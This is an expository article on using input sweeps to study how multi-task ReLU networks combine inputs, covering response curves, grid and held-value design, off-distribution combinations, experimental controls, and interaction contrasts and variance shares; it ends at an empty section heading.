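# Input sweeps for analysing how a multi-task neural network combines its inputs

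## What an input sweep is and what it measures

An input sweep is an experiment on a trained neural network. The investigator runs the network many times, setting one input to a series of chosen values while holding the others fixed, and records how the network responds. Sweeps are particularly useful for a multi-task network, which is trained to perform two or more tasks. The tasks usually share internal elements, so the answer to one task may depend on the input of another. A sweep measures whether it does and what form the dependence takes.

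The smallest case has two numbers as inputs, a for task A and b for task B, and two outputs, yA and yB. Between inputs and outputs sits a layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A common choice of function is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024), in *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, write the outputs of a network with one such layer as

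f(x) = Σₖ vₖ · ReLU(wₖ · x + dₖ) + a linear term that bypasses the hidden units.

Here x is the list of inputs, wₖ holds the weights into hidden unit k, dₖ is the unit's constant, and vₖ holds one outgoing weight for each output. A hidden unit can therefore depend on both a and b and affect both yA and yB. The formula doesn't separate the tasks, so any separation comes from the weights learned in training.

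Training affects whether tasks that use the same input share a hidden representation of it. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) describes two extremes. If all the tasks share one representation, the network learns faster, but tasks interfere when two run at once. If each task has its own representation, learning takes longer, but the tasks don't interfere. The paper reports that training on one task at a time generally produces shared representations, while training on several at once produces separate ones.

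### The vocabulary of a sweep

The swept input is the one the investigator varies, and the grid is the series of values it takes. A held input stays fixed at its held value. A response curve plots an output or a hidden unit's activation against one swept input. A response surface plots the same quantity over a grid of two swept inputs, and each response curve is a slice through that surface. A one-at-a-time sweep varies a single input, whereas a joint sweep covers all combinations of values of two or more inputs.

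In a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, a response curve consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks, where a unit switches on or off. In the one-input networks that Nakhleh and colleagues analyse, each kink corresponds to one hidden unit. Once that unit's incoming weight has been scaled to 1, the change in each output's slope at the kink equals the unit's outgoing weight to that output.

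A careful sweep records every output. Suppose task A's input, a, runs from 0 to 2 while task B's input, b, stays at 1. The curve for yA shows how task A responds to its own input. If task B does not depend on a, the curve for yB should be flat. Any slope in it is a cross-task effect, which is a change in one task's output caused by changing another task's input. These effects can occur in only one direction, so a flat yB curve in a sweep of a does not show whether b affects yA.

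An investigator who has access to the hidden units also records their activations. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, did something close to this with image classifiers that take two or three images at once and label each of them. For the two-image network, they fixed one image, varied the other across the dataset, and computed the variance of each hidden unit's total input, averaging over choices of the fixed image. They found that each of the network's 8,190 totals varied with one of the images and hardly at all with the other, and concluded that the network had split into separate subnetworks. The variance shows that a unit responds to an image, but not the shape of the response. A curve over a grid would show that shape, though even matching curves don't establish a network's internal structure.

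### Three arrangements of tasks

So far, input a has belonged to task A and input b to task B. Many networks called "multi-task" are arranged differently, and the arrangement determines how a sweep can be interpreted. Ravi and colleagues define a task as a mapping from one kind of input, such as images, to one kind of output, such as object categories. They use "multitasking" only for performing several tasks in a single run of the network, each with its own input and output. "Multi-task learning" typically refers to tasks that map the same input to different outputs.

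Havasi's classifiers take several separate images and label them all at once. During training the images are drawn independently from the training set, so nothing in one image helps with labelling another, and any influence between them is interference. The toy network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) is much smaller, with 100 inputs, only 50 hidden units and a separate output for each input. In networks like these, the investigator can literally hold the other task's inputs fixed, for example by setting b to 0.5 while varying a.

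The term "cross-task effect" does not apply to a network with one shared input and several outputs. The networks of Nakhleh and colleagues, for example, fit different sets of labels to the same data points. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes a single network that predicts both a treatment and its outcome from the same background variables. Such networks have no separate input b to hold fixed. An investigator can still sweep one background variable and hold the rest fixed, but that variable is an input to both tasks, so any change in yB is task B's response to its own input.

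The remaining arrangement uses a task cue, an extra input that selects which task the network performs. Ravi and colleagues built a network of this kind for a simulated drone. Its two inputs, a GPS location and a camera image, and two outputs, a position in the image and a type of object, give four possible tasks. The cue acts through learned weights on both the hidden units and the outputs. Suppose the investigator sweeps the GPS location while the cue selects "name the object at this location". If the other task is naming the object in the image, the image can be held fixed, but the cue has switched that task off, so the image can at most interfere with the selected task. If the other task is finding the GPS location in the image, its input is the one being swept, so it can't be held fixed. The cue must also be held fixed, and its value determines which function the sweep traces.

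These categories can overlap within one network. Ravi and colleagues cue two tasks at once by adding the two cues together, and when those tasks have different inputs and outputs, the network is again in the separate-inputs category.

### Three patterns in the response curves

When the inputs are separate, the basic experiment is to sweep a twice, once at b = 0 and once at b = 1, and compare the two curves for yA. For example, three networks might have learned slightly different functions for task A.

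| a | All three networks, b = 0 | yA = 2a, b = 1 | yA = 2a + b, b = 1 | yA = 2a + ab, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

At b = 0 the three are indistinguishable, which is why one sweep is never enough to look for an effect of b.

For yA = 2a, the curves at b = 0 and b = 1 coincide, so yA is independent of b. For yA = 2a + b, the curve at b = 1 has the same slope as the curve at b = 0 but lies one unit above it. This is an additive cross-task effect, in which task B's input shifts task A's answer without changing its response to a. For yA = 2a + ab, which equals (2 + b) · a, the slope rises from 2 at b = 0 to 3 at b = 1. This is an interaction, in which the size of b's effect depends on a. At a = 0, b has no effect, so someone who tested b only at that point would wrongly report independence.

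A response is additive if it equals f(a) + g(b) for some functions f and g. The interaction is the part of the response that no such sum can reproduce. If yA is additive, moving a from 0 to 1 changes it by the same amount whatever b is. In the last network, the change is 2 at b = 0 and 3 at b = 1, so yA is not additive. Numerical measures of interaction build on comparisons of this kind.

Readers can make the same check by eye on a plot. *midr* (2025), a paper on explaining black-box models, describes centred curves, which are made by subtracting from each curve its value at a reference point. Centring at a = 0 makes the two curves for 2a + b coincide, while the curves for 2a + ab still diverge.

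If the curves for two held values of b match, b made no difference between those two values over the range of a in the grid. It may still matter at other values. For example, the function 2a + ab(b − 1) equals 2a at both b = 0 and b = 1, but at b = 2 its slope in a is 4.

### How a sweep differs from a test score

A sweep describes the function that the network computes, point by point, including at combinations of inputs that may be rare in a test set. It needs no correct answers, unlike test accuracy, which compares outputs with correct answers and averages over the test examples.

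Two networks can have the same test error but quite different sweeps. Suppose the correct answer to task A is 2a, and a and b vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. A network that computes 2a + ab has a mean squared error of 1/9, since a² and b² each average 1/3. A network that computes 2a + b/√3 has the same error. Sweeping a at two values of b distinguishes them, because the first network's lines have different slopes and the second's are parallel. However, the test error weights errors by how often they occur, whereas a large effect at b = 1 in a sweep may matter very little if b is almost never 1 in use.

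### Origins and other names

An input sweep is a one-factor-at-a-time experiment, in which a researcher changes one condition and keeps everything else the same. Neural networks suit this design unusually well because the other inputs can be held exactly constant, and an ordinary trained network always gives the same output for the same input. As in other experiments of this kind, however, varying factors one at a time around a single baseline cannot detect interactions between them.

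Ecologists were using the method on neural networks by the mid-1990s. In *Role of some environmental variables in trout abundance models using neural networks*, Lek, Belaud and colleagues (1996) trained a network with eight hidden units to predict trout density from eight measurements of a stream, including elevation, depth and the area of shelter. The data came from 232 stretches of 13 streams in the French Pyrenees. To find out what the network had learned, they moved one "free" variable at a time through 12 evenly spaced values between its observed minimum and maximum, and kept the seven "blocked" variables constant. Because the results depended on the level of the blocked variables, they repeated each sweep with all seven at their minimum, first quartile, median, third quartile and maximum. This took 60 runs per variable, or 480 in all. They then took the median of the five responses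 at each point.

The resulting profiles were mostly believable. Predicted density rose with shelter up to about 2% of the area and then levelled off, as an earlier conventional analysis had found. It peaked at elevations between 600 and 1,000 metres. Lek and colleagues nevertheless called the approach preliminary. They worried most that some of the fictitious streams they fed to the network might be physically impossible, or at least unlike anything in its training data.

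Taking the median hides interactions between inputs. If yA = 2a + ab, the median over five values of b is the curve at the middle value, so the plot doesn't show that the slope in a changes with b. A later blog post, *Sensitivity analysis for neural networks*, implements the profile method in R and keeps the curves separate, with one line for each level of the held variables. Its example has two outputs that share all eight inputs. The held variables still move together from level to level, so a gap between two lines can't be traced to any one of them.

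"Input sweep" is a descriptive label for a procedure that has many other names. Ecologists call it the "profile method" or "sensitivity analysis". Statisticians use the term ceteris paribus ("other things equal") curve for a version that starts from one real observation and varies a single feature. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) draw such a curve for every observation and call the result an individual conditional expectation plot, or ICE plot. The older partial dependence plot shows only the average of those curves. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) points out that both plots take the values of the features held fixed from a dataset. A designed sweep would set those values deliberately.

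Researchers who study the internals of networks have their own names for the results of input sweeps. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) uses "input-output response" for curves from a 100-input network in which one input is active and the other 99 stay at zero. An operand plot is a response surface for arithmetic in a language model. It shows the activity of one internal feature for all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. In neuroscience, a tuning curve plots a neuron's firing rate against some property of a stimulus.

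The choice between averaged and individual curves matters more than the name because an average can hide interactions. Goldstein and colleagues introduced ICE plots, which show the individual curves, for this reason. In the network that computes 2a + ab, the average can hide the interaction completely. If b is 1 in half the observations and −1 in the other half, sweeping a gives individual curves with slopes of 3 and 1. Their average has a slope of 2, the same as for a network that computes only 2a.

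## Choosing the swept inputs, the held values and the grid

Designing a sweep involves four decisions: which input to vary, over what range, at what spacing, and at which values to hold the rest. A poor choice in any of them can hide a real cross-task effect, and a network small enough to work out by hand shows how. It has two inputs, a and b, which both lie between 0 and 1. Each task has a hidden unit of its own, and a third unit, s, takes both inputs:

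s = ReLU(a + b − 1)

yA = ReLU(a) + 0.5s

yB = ReLU(b)

The shared unit is active only when a + b is greater than 1. It feeds only yA, so b can affect yA but a can't affect yB. Neither input is ever negative, so ReLU(a) equals a and ReLU(b) equals b. Sweeping a at three values of b gives three different curves for yA.

| a | yA at b = 0 | yA at b = 0.5 | yA at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
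| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

At b = 0 the curve is yA = a. At b = 0.5 it follows the same line up to a = 0.5, where the shared unit switches on and the slope rises from 1 to 1.5. At b = 1 the shared unit is on whenever a is above 0, so the curve is yA = 1.5a.

### Which input to vary

Sweeping a with b held at 0, a natural first step in studying task A, doesn't reveal that task A depends on task B. Because a + b never exceeds 1 in this sweep, s stays at 0 and the result is a straight line, which makes the tasks look independent. A finer grid wouldn't change this.

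Sweeping b and recording yA tests for a cross-task effect more directly. With a held at 0, this sweep also misses the effect, since yA stays at 0 for every b. The two sweeps together form a complete one-at-a-time design with a baseline of zero, and that design never turns the shared unit on. But with a held at 1, the sweep of b gives yA = 1 + 0.5b, which shows the effect. For a cross-task question, it therefore makes sense to sweep the other task's input while the task under study is active.

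Sometimes inputs should be varied as a group. A single pixel means little, so Havasi and colleagues swapped whole images. If one input is calculated from another, such as the square of a length, the two have to change together, or almost every run will use an impossible combination of values.

### Range and spacing

A sweep usually covers the range of the data. The documentation of an R function for the profile method, *Conduct a sensitivity analysis of model responses in a neural network*, gives a default of 100 values between the smallest and largest observation. With this default, a single outlier can stretch the sweep into a region with almost no data. *Learning from methylomes*, a study that used deep learning to relate traits of balsam poplars to chemical marks on their DNA, instead describes a grid of 99 values for each input, from its 1st percentile to its 99th. Percentiles put more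 grid points where the data are dense, but they work badly for an input that is usually zero. If an input is 0 in 95% of examples, about 95 of its 99 values are 0.

Spacing determines which kinks a sweep can find. Suppose b = 0.25, so the true kink is at a = 0.75. A sweep at a = 0, 0.5 and 1 gives outputs of 0, 0.5 and 1.125. The slope appears to rise from 1 to 1.25 at a = 0.5, so both the size and the location of the change are wrong. With a spacing of 0.1, the slope is 1 up to a = 0.7, then 1.25 between 0.7 and 0.8, then 1.5. The middle slope is halfway between its neighbours, so the kink must be halfway along that interval, at 0.75.

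That calculation assumes a single kink in the interval. Several kinks close together can cancel out, leaving the values at the grid points unaffected. A simple check is to halve the spacing and see whether the curve changes, which takes 20 more runs for a sweep of 21 values.

### Where to hold the other inputs

**Zero** is the obvious held value when it means that an input is absent, and Bhagat and colleagues used it for the 99 inactive inputs in their sweeps. It shows what one input does when the others are absent. However, a ReLU unit may need contributions from two inputs before it switches on, and holding one at zero removes its contribution. The meaning of zero also depends on how the data are coded. If the inputs have been rescaled to average zero, holding them at zero is the same as holding them at the mean. In unscaled data, zero can be an impossible value, such as for the depth of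 a stream.

**The mean** gives a single curve near the middle of the data. In the example, the kink is visible at b = 0.5 but not at b = 0. However, the curve can't show that the kink depends on b, because a network that computes yA = a + 0.5 · ReLU(a − 0.5), without using b, has the same curve. The mean may also be a value that never occurs, such as 0.5 for an input that is always 0 or 1.

Holding the other input at **several quantiles** in turn solves the attribution problem when there is only one held input. With b at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the kink moves through a = 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and only a unit that takes both inputs could produce that. Lek and colleagues had seven held inputs and moved them all to the same quantile together, which produces unusual combinations even when the inputs are unrelated. If seven inputs are independent, the chance that all of them lie in their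 top tenth is one in ten million. If they are related, the combination may be impossible. For this reason, *Conduct a sensitivity analysis of model responses in a neural network* offers the alternative of sorting the data into clusters and holding the other inputs at each cluster's mean in turn.

**Random draws from the data** take the held values from whole training examples, as an ICE plot does, so the held inputs are at least consistent with one another. Averaging the curves would again hide information. If b is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average for yA is a + a²/4, a smooth curve with no kink. Random draws also miss rare cases. If b is above zero in only 1% of examples, 20 draws have an 82% chance of all having b = 0, in which case every curve repeats the original mistake.

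For a network with two tasks, a sensible default is to pick at least three values for the other task's input, including both ends of its range, and to take any remaining inputs from random training examples.

### The cost of varying inputs together

A joint sweep over a and b with 21 values each takes 441 runs and, within the swept range, leaves only the behaviour between grid points untested. The same sweep over 100 inputs would take 21^100 runs, which is infeasible.

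| Design for 100 inputs | Runs |
|---|---|
| One-at-a-time, 21 values each, one baseline | 2,100 |
| The same from 5 baselines | 10,500 |
| Two values per input, every pair | 19,800 |
| One-at-a-time, 21 values each, 20 baselines | 42,000 |
| 21 × 21 grid for every pair | 2,182,950 |
| Full grid over all inputs | about 10¹³² |

Sweeping every pair of inputs raises the number of runs from 2,100 to more than two million, because 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs. Two million runs are quick on a small network but may take too much compute on a large one. Even a full set of pairwise grids holds the other 98 inputs at one baseline, so it can miss a unit that needs three inputs to switch on.

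Varying one input at a time from a fixed starting point needs the fewest model runs, but it can leave most of the input space unexplored. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave a geometric proof of this inefficiency, which Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain with a cube whose sides have length 1. An investigator who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time by up to 1/2 never leaves the sphere that just touches the cube's faces. In three dimensions the sphere fills about half the cube, but in ten dimensions it fills 0.25%, leaving at least 99.75% unexplored. In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli illustrates the problem with a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only at a particular combination of inputs.

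The 99.75% figure can mislead, because any finite set of runs, including a joint grid, occupies no volume. The problem with one-at-a-time runs is that they never reach the corners, where several inputs are far from the baseline at once. How much that matters depends on how often the corners occur in use, and they may be very rare when most inputs are usually zero. Saltelli and colleagues also acknowledge the main advantage of one-at-a-time designs, that any change in the output must come from the one input that moved. They are mostly concerned with ranking inputs by how much uncertainty they contribute, and a poor ranking matters more there than in a sweep meant to show the shape of a response. But their objection still applies when the aim is to find cross-task effects. A one-at-a-time design with a baseline of zero fails to find them even in the example network, which has only two inputs.

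One compromise is a factorial design, in which each input has a few levels and the experimenter runs combinations of them. With levels of 0 and 1, the example needs four runs. Raising a from 0 to 1 adds 1 to yA when b = 0 and 1.5 when b = 1, which reveals the interaction. The levels have to be far enough apart, because with 0 and 0.5 both increases would be 0.5 and the interaction wouldn't show. With 100 inputs, even two levels give too many combinations to run them all, so experimenters run a selected fraction and accept that they can't tell some interactions apart.

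Space-filling samples spread points through the whole input space. A Latin hypercube, a common kind, divides each input's range into as many equal strips as there are points and puts one point in each strip. Kucherenko warns in slides on sampling that this guarantees good coverage of each input separately but not of their combinations. In an extreme case for the example network, the points (0.1, 0.9), (0.3, 0.7), (0.5, 0.5), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1) form a valid Latin hypercube, but a + b = 1 at all of them, so the shared unit stays off. Discrepancy measures this kind of uneven coverage. It is the largest difference, over all boxes with one corner at the origin, between the share of points inside the box and the box's share of the total volume. Independent random points would do much better here, because each has a 1 in 2 chance of turning the shared unit on, so the chance that ten of them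 all miss is 1 in 1,024.

Repeating the one-at-a-time sweeps from many random baselines can show that an effect exists and also trace its curve, which a scatter of points doesn't do. Saltelli and colleagues classify methods that take single-input steps at many locations as global, meaning that they explore the whole input space. Twenty baselines take 42,000 runs, about 2% of the number needed to grid every pair. The investigator can then reserve the 21 × 21 grids for pairs that look interesting. Ten such pairs need 4,410 runs.

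### Combinations that training never included

A grid pairs values whether or not they ever occur together. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model with inputs for gender and pregnancy. Varying one independently of the other produces inputs that describe pregnant men. A neural network still returns an ordinary-looking number for an impossible input, whereas a physical simulation might crash.

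Hooker and Mentch measured how unreliable these numbers can be. In one simulation, the correct answer was the first of two inputs plus a little noise, and the second input was irrelevant. The two inputs were strongly correlated, so the data lay along the diagonal of a square, leaving two corners nearly empty. They trained 100 networks with 20 hidden units each, and the spread between the networks' outputs grew sharply away from the diagonal. Curves for individual observations followed the true relationship reasonably well where there were data but could depart far from it elsewhere.

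This problem arises only when the inputs are related and the model is flexible. In a second simulation, with ten inputs of which two were correlated, neural networks and random forests overstated the importance of the correlated pair, while linear models ranked all ten correctly. When the inputs were independent, all three kinds of model agreed. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends partial dependence and ICE plots mainly for independent inputs. Some multi-task networks have independent inputs by design. Havasi's classifiers, for example, were trained on independently drawn images, so any pairing of images from the dataset is a fair test.

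Some training arrangements leave out part of the square that a joint sweep covers. Suppose the example network had trained only on cases where a + b was at most 1, perhaps because one task was always nearly idle while the other ran. The shared unit would then affect the output only in the half of the square that training left out. If the unit was off for every training example from the start, ordinary gradient training couldn't have changed its weights, because small changes to them wouldn't have changed the error. The weights would still have their random starting values, apart from any weight decay. A joint sweep would find a real interaction in the network's function, but the interaction would come from the random initialisation and not from learning.

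There are several ways to keep track of such cells:

- **Mark the data on each curve.** Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each ICE curve at the observed value of the swept input. In one of their simulations, the data left one quadrant of the input square empty. The dots made the gap obvious, while the curves continued through it as if nothing had changed.
- **Change the line style.** Hooker and Mentch draw each curve as a solid line only over values of the swept input that are plausible given the held ones. They could calculate that range because they had generated the data themselves. With real data the investigator has to estimate it.
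- **Drop cells outside the convex hull.** The hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points, and the R package described in *Introduction to pdp* can restrict a two-input grid to it. A hull can still contain empty regions. For data like Goldstein's, which fill three quadrants of a square, it takes in half of the empty one. The check also covers only the two swept inputs and not the held ones.
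- **Count neighbours.** For a small number of inputs, the simplest approach is to count the training examples in or near each cell and grey out those with too few.

Some methods avoid creating remote points. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) begins with one that fails, which averages the outputs over training examples with similar values of the swept input. Suppose that b was always close to a when the example network was trained. Among examples with a near 0.8, yB averages about 0.8, and this average rises with a. The plot therefore makes a appear to affect task B, although the rise is due entirely to b.

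Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects, divides the range of a into short intervals. For each training example in an interval, it moves a from one end of the interval to the other, keeps b at that example's own value, and records the change in output. It then averages the changes within each interval and adds up the averages along the range. For yB every change is zero, so the curve is correctly flat. For yA the slope is 1 below about a = 0.5 and 1.5 above it. This accurately describes a's effect near the data, but it doesn't show that the kink depends on b, because a and b always vary together in the training data.

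*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) generates new values by converting each input to a normal distribution, predicting one input from the others, shuffling the prediction errors among the examples, and converting back. With two inputs whose correlation was 0.95, plain shuffling scattered points far from the data. Shuffling the errors without the conversion brought the points closer but left some outside the possible range, and the full procedure kept them within the region covered by the original data. For a sweep, this method gives a plausible range of a for each value of b. The range is guaranteed to be plausible only if a Gaussian copula (roughly, a set of bell-curve correlations) describes how the inputs are related, which it doesn't when the data have an empty quadrant.

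### Leaving the training range on purpose

All of this advice assumes that the aim is to describe how the network behaves in normal use. If the aim is to find out what function the network computes, unusual input combinations can be the most informative. The example network, trained only where a + b is at most 1, gives the same answers on every training example as a network that has no shared unit and computes yA = a, so a sweep that stays close to the data could not tell them apart. At a = b = 1, the example network gives 1.5 and the other gives 1.

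Extending the range of a single input can also help. With b held at 0, sweeping a from −1 to 2 produces two kinks in yA, one at a = 0, where task A's own unit switches on, and another at a = 1, where the shared unit does. Between 0 and 1, the same sweep is a straight line. If b then moves to 0.2, the second kink shifts to a = 0.8 and the first does not move, which shows that only the second involves b (although matching kinks to hidden units is much harder in a larger network). Hooker and Mentch make the related point that if a model contains a threshold far from every observation, the input will seem hardly to matter under methods that look only at small changes near the data.

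I would treat the two kinds of run as answers to separate questions, and so plot them separately.

An effect that appears only outside the training range may never matter in practice, and it may differ in another network trained on the same data.

### Controls

The first control is to train several networks that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and to run the same sweep on each. A cross-task effect that appears in one network out of ten is weak evidence about the tasks or the architecture. The curves from different seeds should be kept separate, because averaging them could smooth away their kinks. Hidden units shouldn't be matched by number across networks, because unit 7 in one has no particular relation to unit 7 in another. Results can also vary with other settings. Goldstein and colleagues caution that their neural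 network plots are highly sensitive to the number of hidden units and to the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

The second control is an untrained network. With random weights, almost every hidden unit receives both a and b and feeds both outputs, so kinks, cross-task effects and interactions are present before training. Finding them afterwards doesn't show that the network learned them. Comparing each trained network with its own initial state, with the outputs on a common scale, is more informative. If training has reduced b's effect on yA from large to small, it has partly separated the tasks, even though the final sweep still shows some interference.

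It also helps to run the whole analysis on a network with a known answer, such as the three-unit example. Hooker and Mentch used simulated data for the same reason, because we can judge a diagnostic only if we know what it should find. If the analysis fails to detect the shared unit in that example, we can't trust it when it finds independence in a larger network.

Finally, before looking at the plots, the investigator should write down the swept inputs, their ranges, the held values, the number of seeds, the treatment of off-distribution cells and a rule for what counts as an effect. The rule might be that yA changes by more than 0.05 as b goes from 0 to 1 in at least eight networks out of ten. Without a rule, someone who browses 4,950 response surfaces is bound to find a few that look striking.

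Goldstein and colleagues propose a line-up for plots that people judge by eye. They fit an additive model to the data and use it to generate 19 artificial datasets in which the swept input doesn't interact with the others. They then train a new model on each dataset and hide the real plot among the plots from these 19 models. If there is no interaction, a viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real plot. In data from a depression trial, the real plot was easy to identify. For a neural network trained on wine ratings, it was easy to confuse with one of the artificial plots, and they concluded that the evidence for an interaction was modest. The line-up tests whether the interaction exists in the process that produced the data. The sweep alone can establish whether the trained network contains an interaction at the points it covers.

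An investigator can still freely explore the plots from half of the seeds, write down a prediction, and test it on the other half.

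## Separating own effects, cross-task effects and interactions

Response curves can show that task B's input affects task A, but comparing that effect between networks takes numbers. The simplest comes from four runs, with each input at 0 and at 1:

interaction contrast = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

Here f(a,b) is the output under study. The contrast is the effect of a when b = 1 minus its effect when b = 0, or [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]. In the network whose shared unit adds 0.5 · ReLU(a + b − 1) to yA, the contrast is (1.5 − 0) − (1 − 0) = 0.5 for yA and (1 − 1) − (0 − 0) = 0 for yB.

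The same four runs also give the effect of each input alone. Raising a from 0 to 1 with b at 0 adds 1 to yA, which is task A's own effect, and raising b with a at 0 adds nothing. These two effects and the contrast of 0.5 add up to 1.5, the change in yA when both inputs rise together. *NObSP* (2026), a method for decomposing a network's output, isolates the interaction of a pair in a similar way. It feeds in the two inputs with all the others at zero, then subtracts the effect of each input alone from their joint effect.

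A network can produce an interaction without multiplying its inputs. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) gives the example of sin(x₁ + x₂), which no sum of separate functions of x₁ and x₂ can reproduce. The shared unit similarly adds a and b, then applies a nonlinear function to the sum. But a unit that takes both inputs doesn't guarantee an interaction in the output, because interactions from different units can cancel. ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a − b) each contain an interaction, but subtracting the second from the first gives a + b, which has none. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, make the same point about models built from if-then rules, where several rules that involve the same inputs can cancel.

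On a finer grid, computing a contrast for each small square shows where the interaction is. With a and b at 0, 0.5 and 1, there are four squares. The contrast is 0 in the square where both inputs are low, 0 where both are high, and 0.25 in each of the other two, which the line a + b = 1 crosses. The four contrasts sum to 0.5. Contrasts can also cancel. For the function 2a + ab(b − 1), with a going from 0 to 1, the contrast is −0.25 between b = 0 and b = 0.5 and 0.25 between b = 0.5 and b = 1, so runs at only the four corners would give a contrast of 0 and miss the interaction.

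Friedman and Popescu define two numeric inputs as interacting when the average square of the output's mixed second derivative is above zero. This definition fails for a network with one layer of ReLU units because the output is piecewise linear, so the mixed derivative is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it doesn't exist. Automatic differentiation would therefore detect no interaction in yA. Differences between grid points don't have this problem.

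### Splitting the variation on a grid

A grid with many squares has many contrasts. To summarise them, an investigator can split every output into four parts:

f(a,b) = mean + effect of a + effect of b + remainder

The effect of a at a given value is the average of that column minus the overall mean, and the effect of b is the average of that row minus the overall mean. The remainder is the interaction. For yA the calculation is:

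| | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | Row mean | Effect of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | −0.111 |
| b = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.583 | −0.028 |
| b = 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.750 | 0.139 |
| Column mean | 0 | 0.583 | 1.250 | 0.611 | |
| Effect of a | −0.611 | −0.028 | 0.639 | | |

Subtracting the mean and both effects from each output leaves the remainder:

| | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
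|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0.111 | 0.028 | −0.139 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.028 | −0.056 | 0.028 |
| b = 1 | −0.139 | 0.028 | 0.111 |

Every row and column of the remainder sums to zero, apart from rounding. The grid pairs each value of a equally often with each value of b, so the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the output. Of the total variance of 0.2793, a accounts for 0.2608 (about 93.4%), b for 0.0108 (about 3.9%) and the remainder for 0.0077 (about 2.8%).

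Both of the smaller shares belong to the cross-task effect, because both would be zero if yA ignored b. Their sum, 6.6%, is the total Sobol index of b. For judging whether task B's input matters to task A, this total is a better measure than b's own 3.9%.

The interaction share is only 2.8%, even though the slope rises by half, from 1 at b = 0 to 1.5 at b = 1, because the decomposition squares departures from the average curve. That curve rises by 1.25 between a = 0 and a = 1, and the rises in the top and bottom rows differ from it by 0.25, or 20%, in opposite directions. Squaring 20% gives 4%, and because the middle row hardly departs from the average, the mean over the three rows is close to 3%. The slopes or the contrast are therefore better for judging how much b can change task A's behaviour, since the share measures how much of the variation over the grid comes from the interaction.

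The split between effects and interaction is partly a convention. In the four-run version, which measures everything from zero, b has no effect of its own on yA and all its influence is interaction. Measured from the average, b does have an effect of its own, because its average effect over the values of a is positive. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that a model with a product term can be split in many ways without changing its output. For example, 2a + ab equals 2.5a + a(b − 0.5), so the coefficient on a can be 2 or 2.5. They argue for the split that leaves the least variance in the interaction. On an evenly weighted grid, subtracting row and column averages produces that split.

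### Why the shares depend on the grid

The same network gives different shares on different grids:

| Values of both a and b | Share of a | Share of b | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5, 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 0, 1 | 92.6% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 93.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Very fine, from 0 to 1 | 94% | 4% | 2% |

The shared unit never switches on in the first grid. In the second grid, it is never off at a point where that would change the output, so yA is a plain sum and all of b's influence counts as b's own effect. An interaction appears only when the grid includes both sides of the kink.

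The share of variance attributed to an interaction also depends on where zero lies in the input range. For the product ab, if each input takes the values 0 and 1, then a, b and their interaction each account for a third of the variance, whereas with the values −1 and 1 the interaction accounts for all of it. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) uses inputs between −1 and 1 so that a model without interactions can't explain any of a product's variance.

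The analyst also chooses how often each input value occurs, and this choice affects the shares. Suppose a is 0 or 1 equally often but b is 1 in only 1% of cases. The interaction share for yA is then about 0.24%, even though the contrast is still 0.5. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) covers the case where several input distributions are plausible, so one function has several decompositions. For a sweep, it makes sense to publish the grid, its weights and the contrast alongside the shares.

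Two functions that seem to combine their inputs differently can have the same pattern of interaction. On a grid of 0s and 1s, AND (1 only when both inputs are 1) has a contrast of 1, and OR (1 when either input is 1) has a contrast of −1. Lengerich and colleagues point out that both are an exclusive-or pattern plus effects of the separate inputs. A table of four outputs allows only one pattern of interaction, so the contrast can give the pattern's size and sign but can't identify the operation. The investigator needs the outputs themselves to identify it.

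### What the general tools average away

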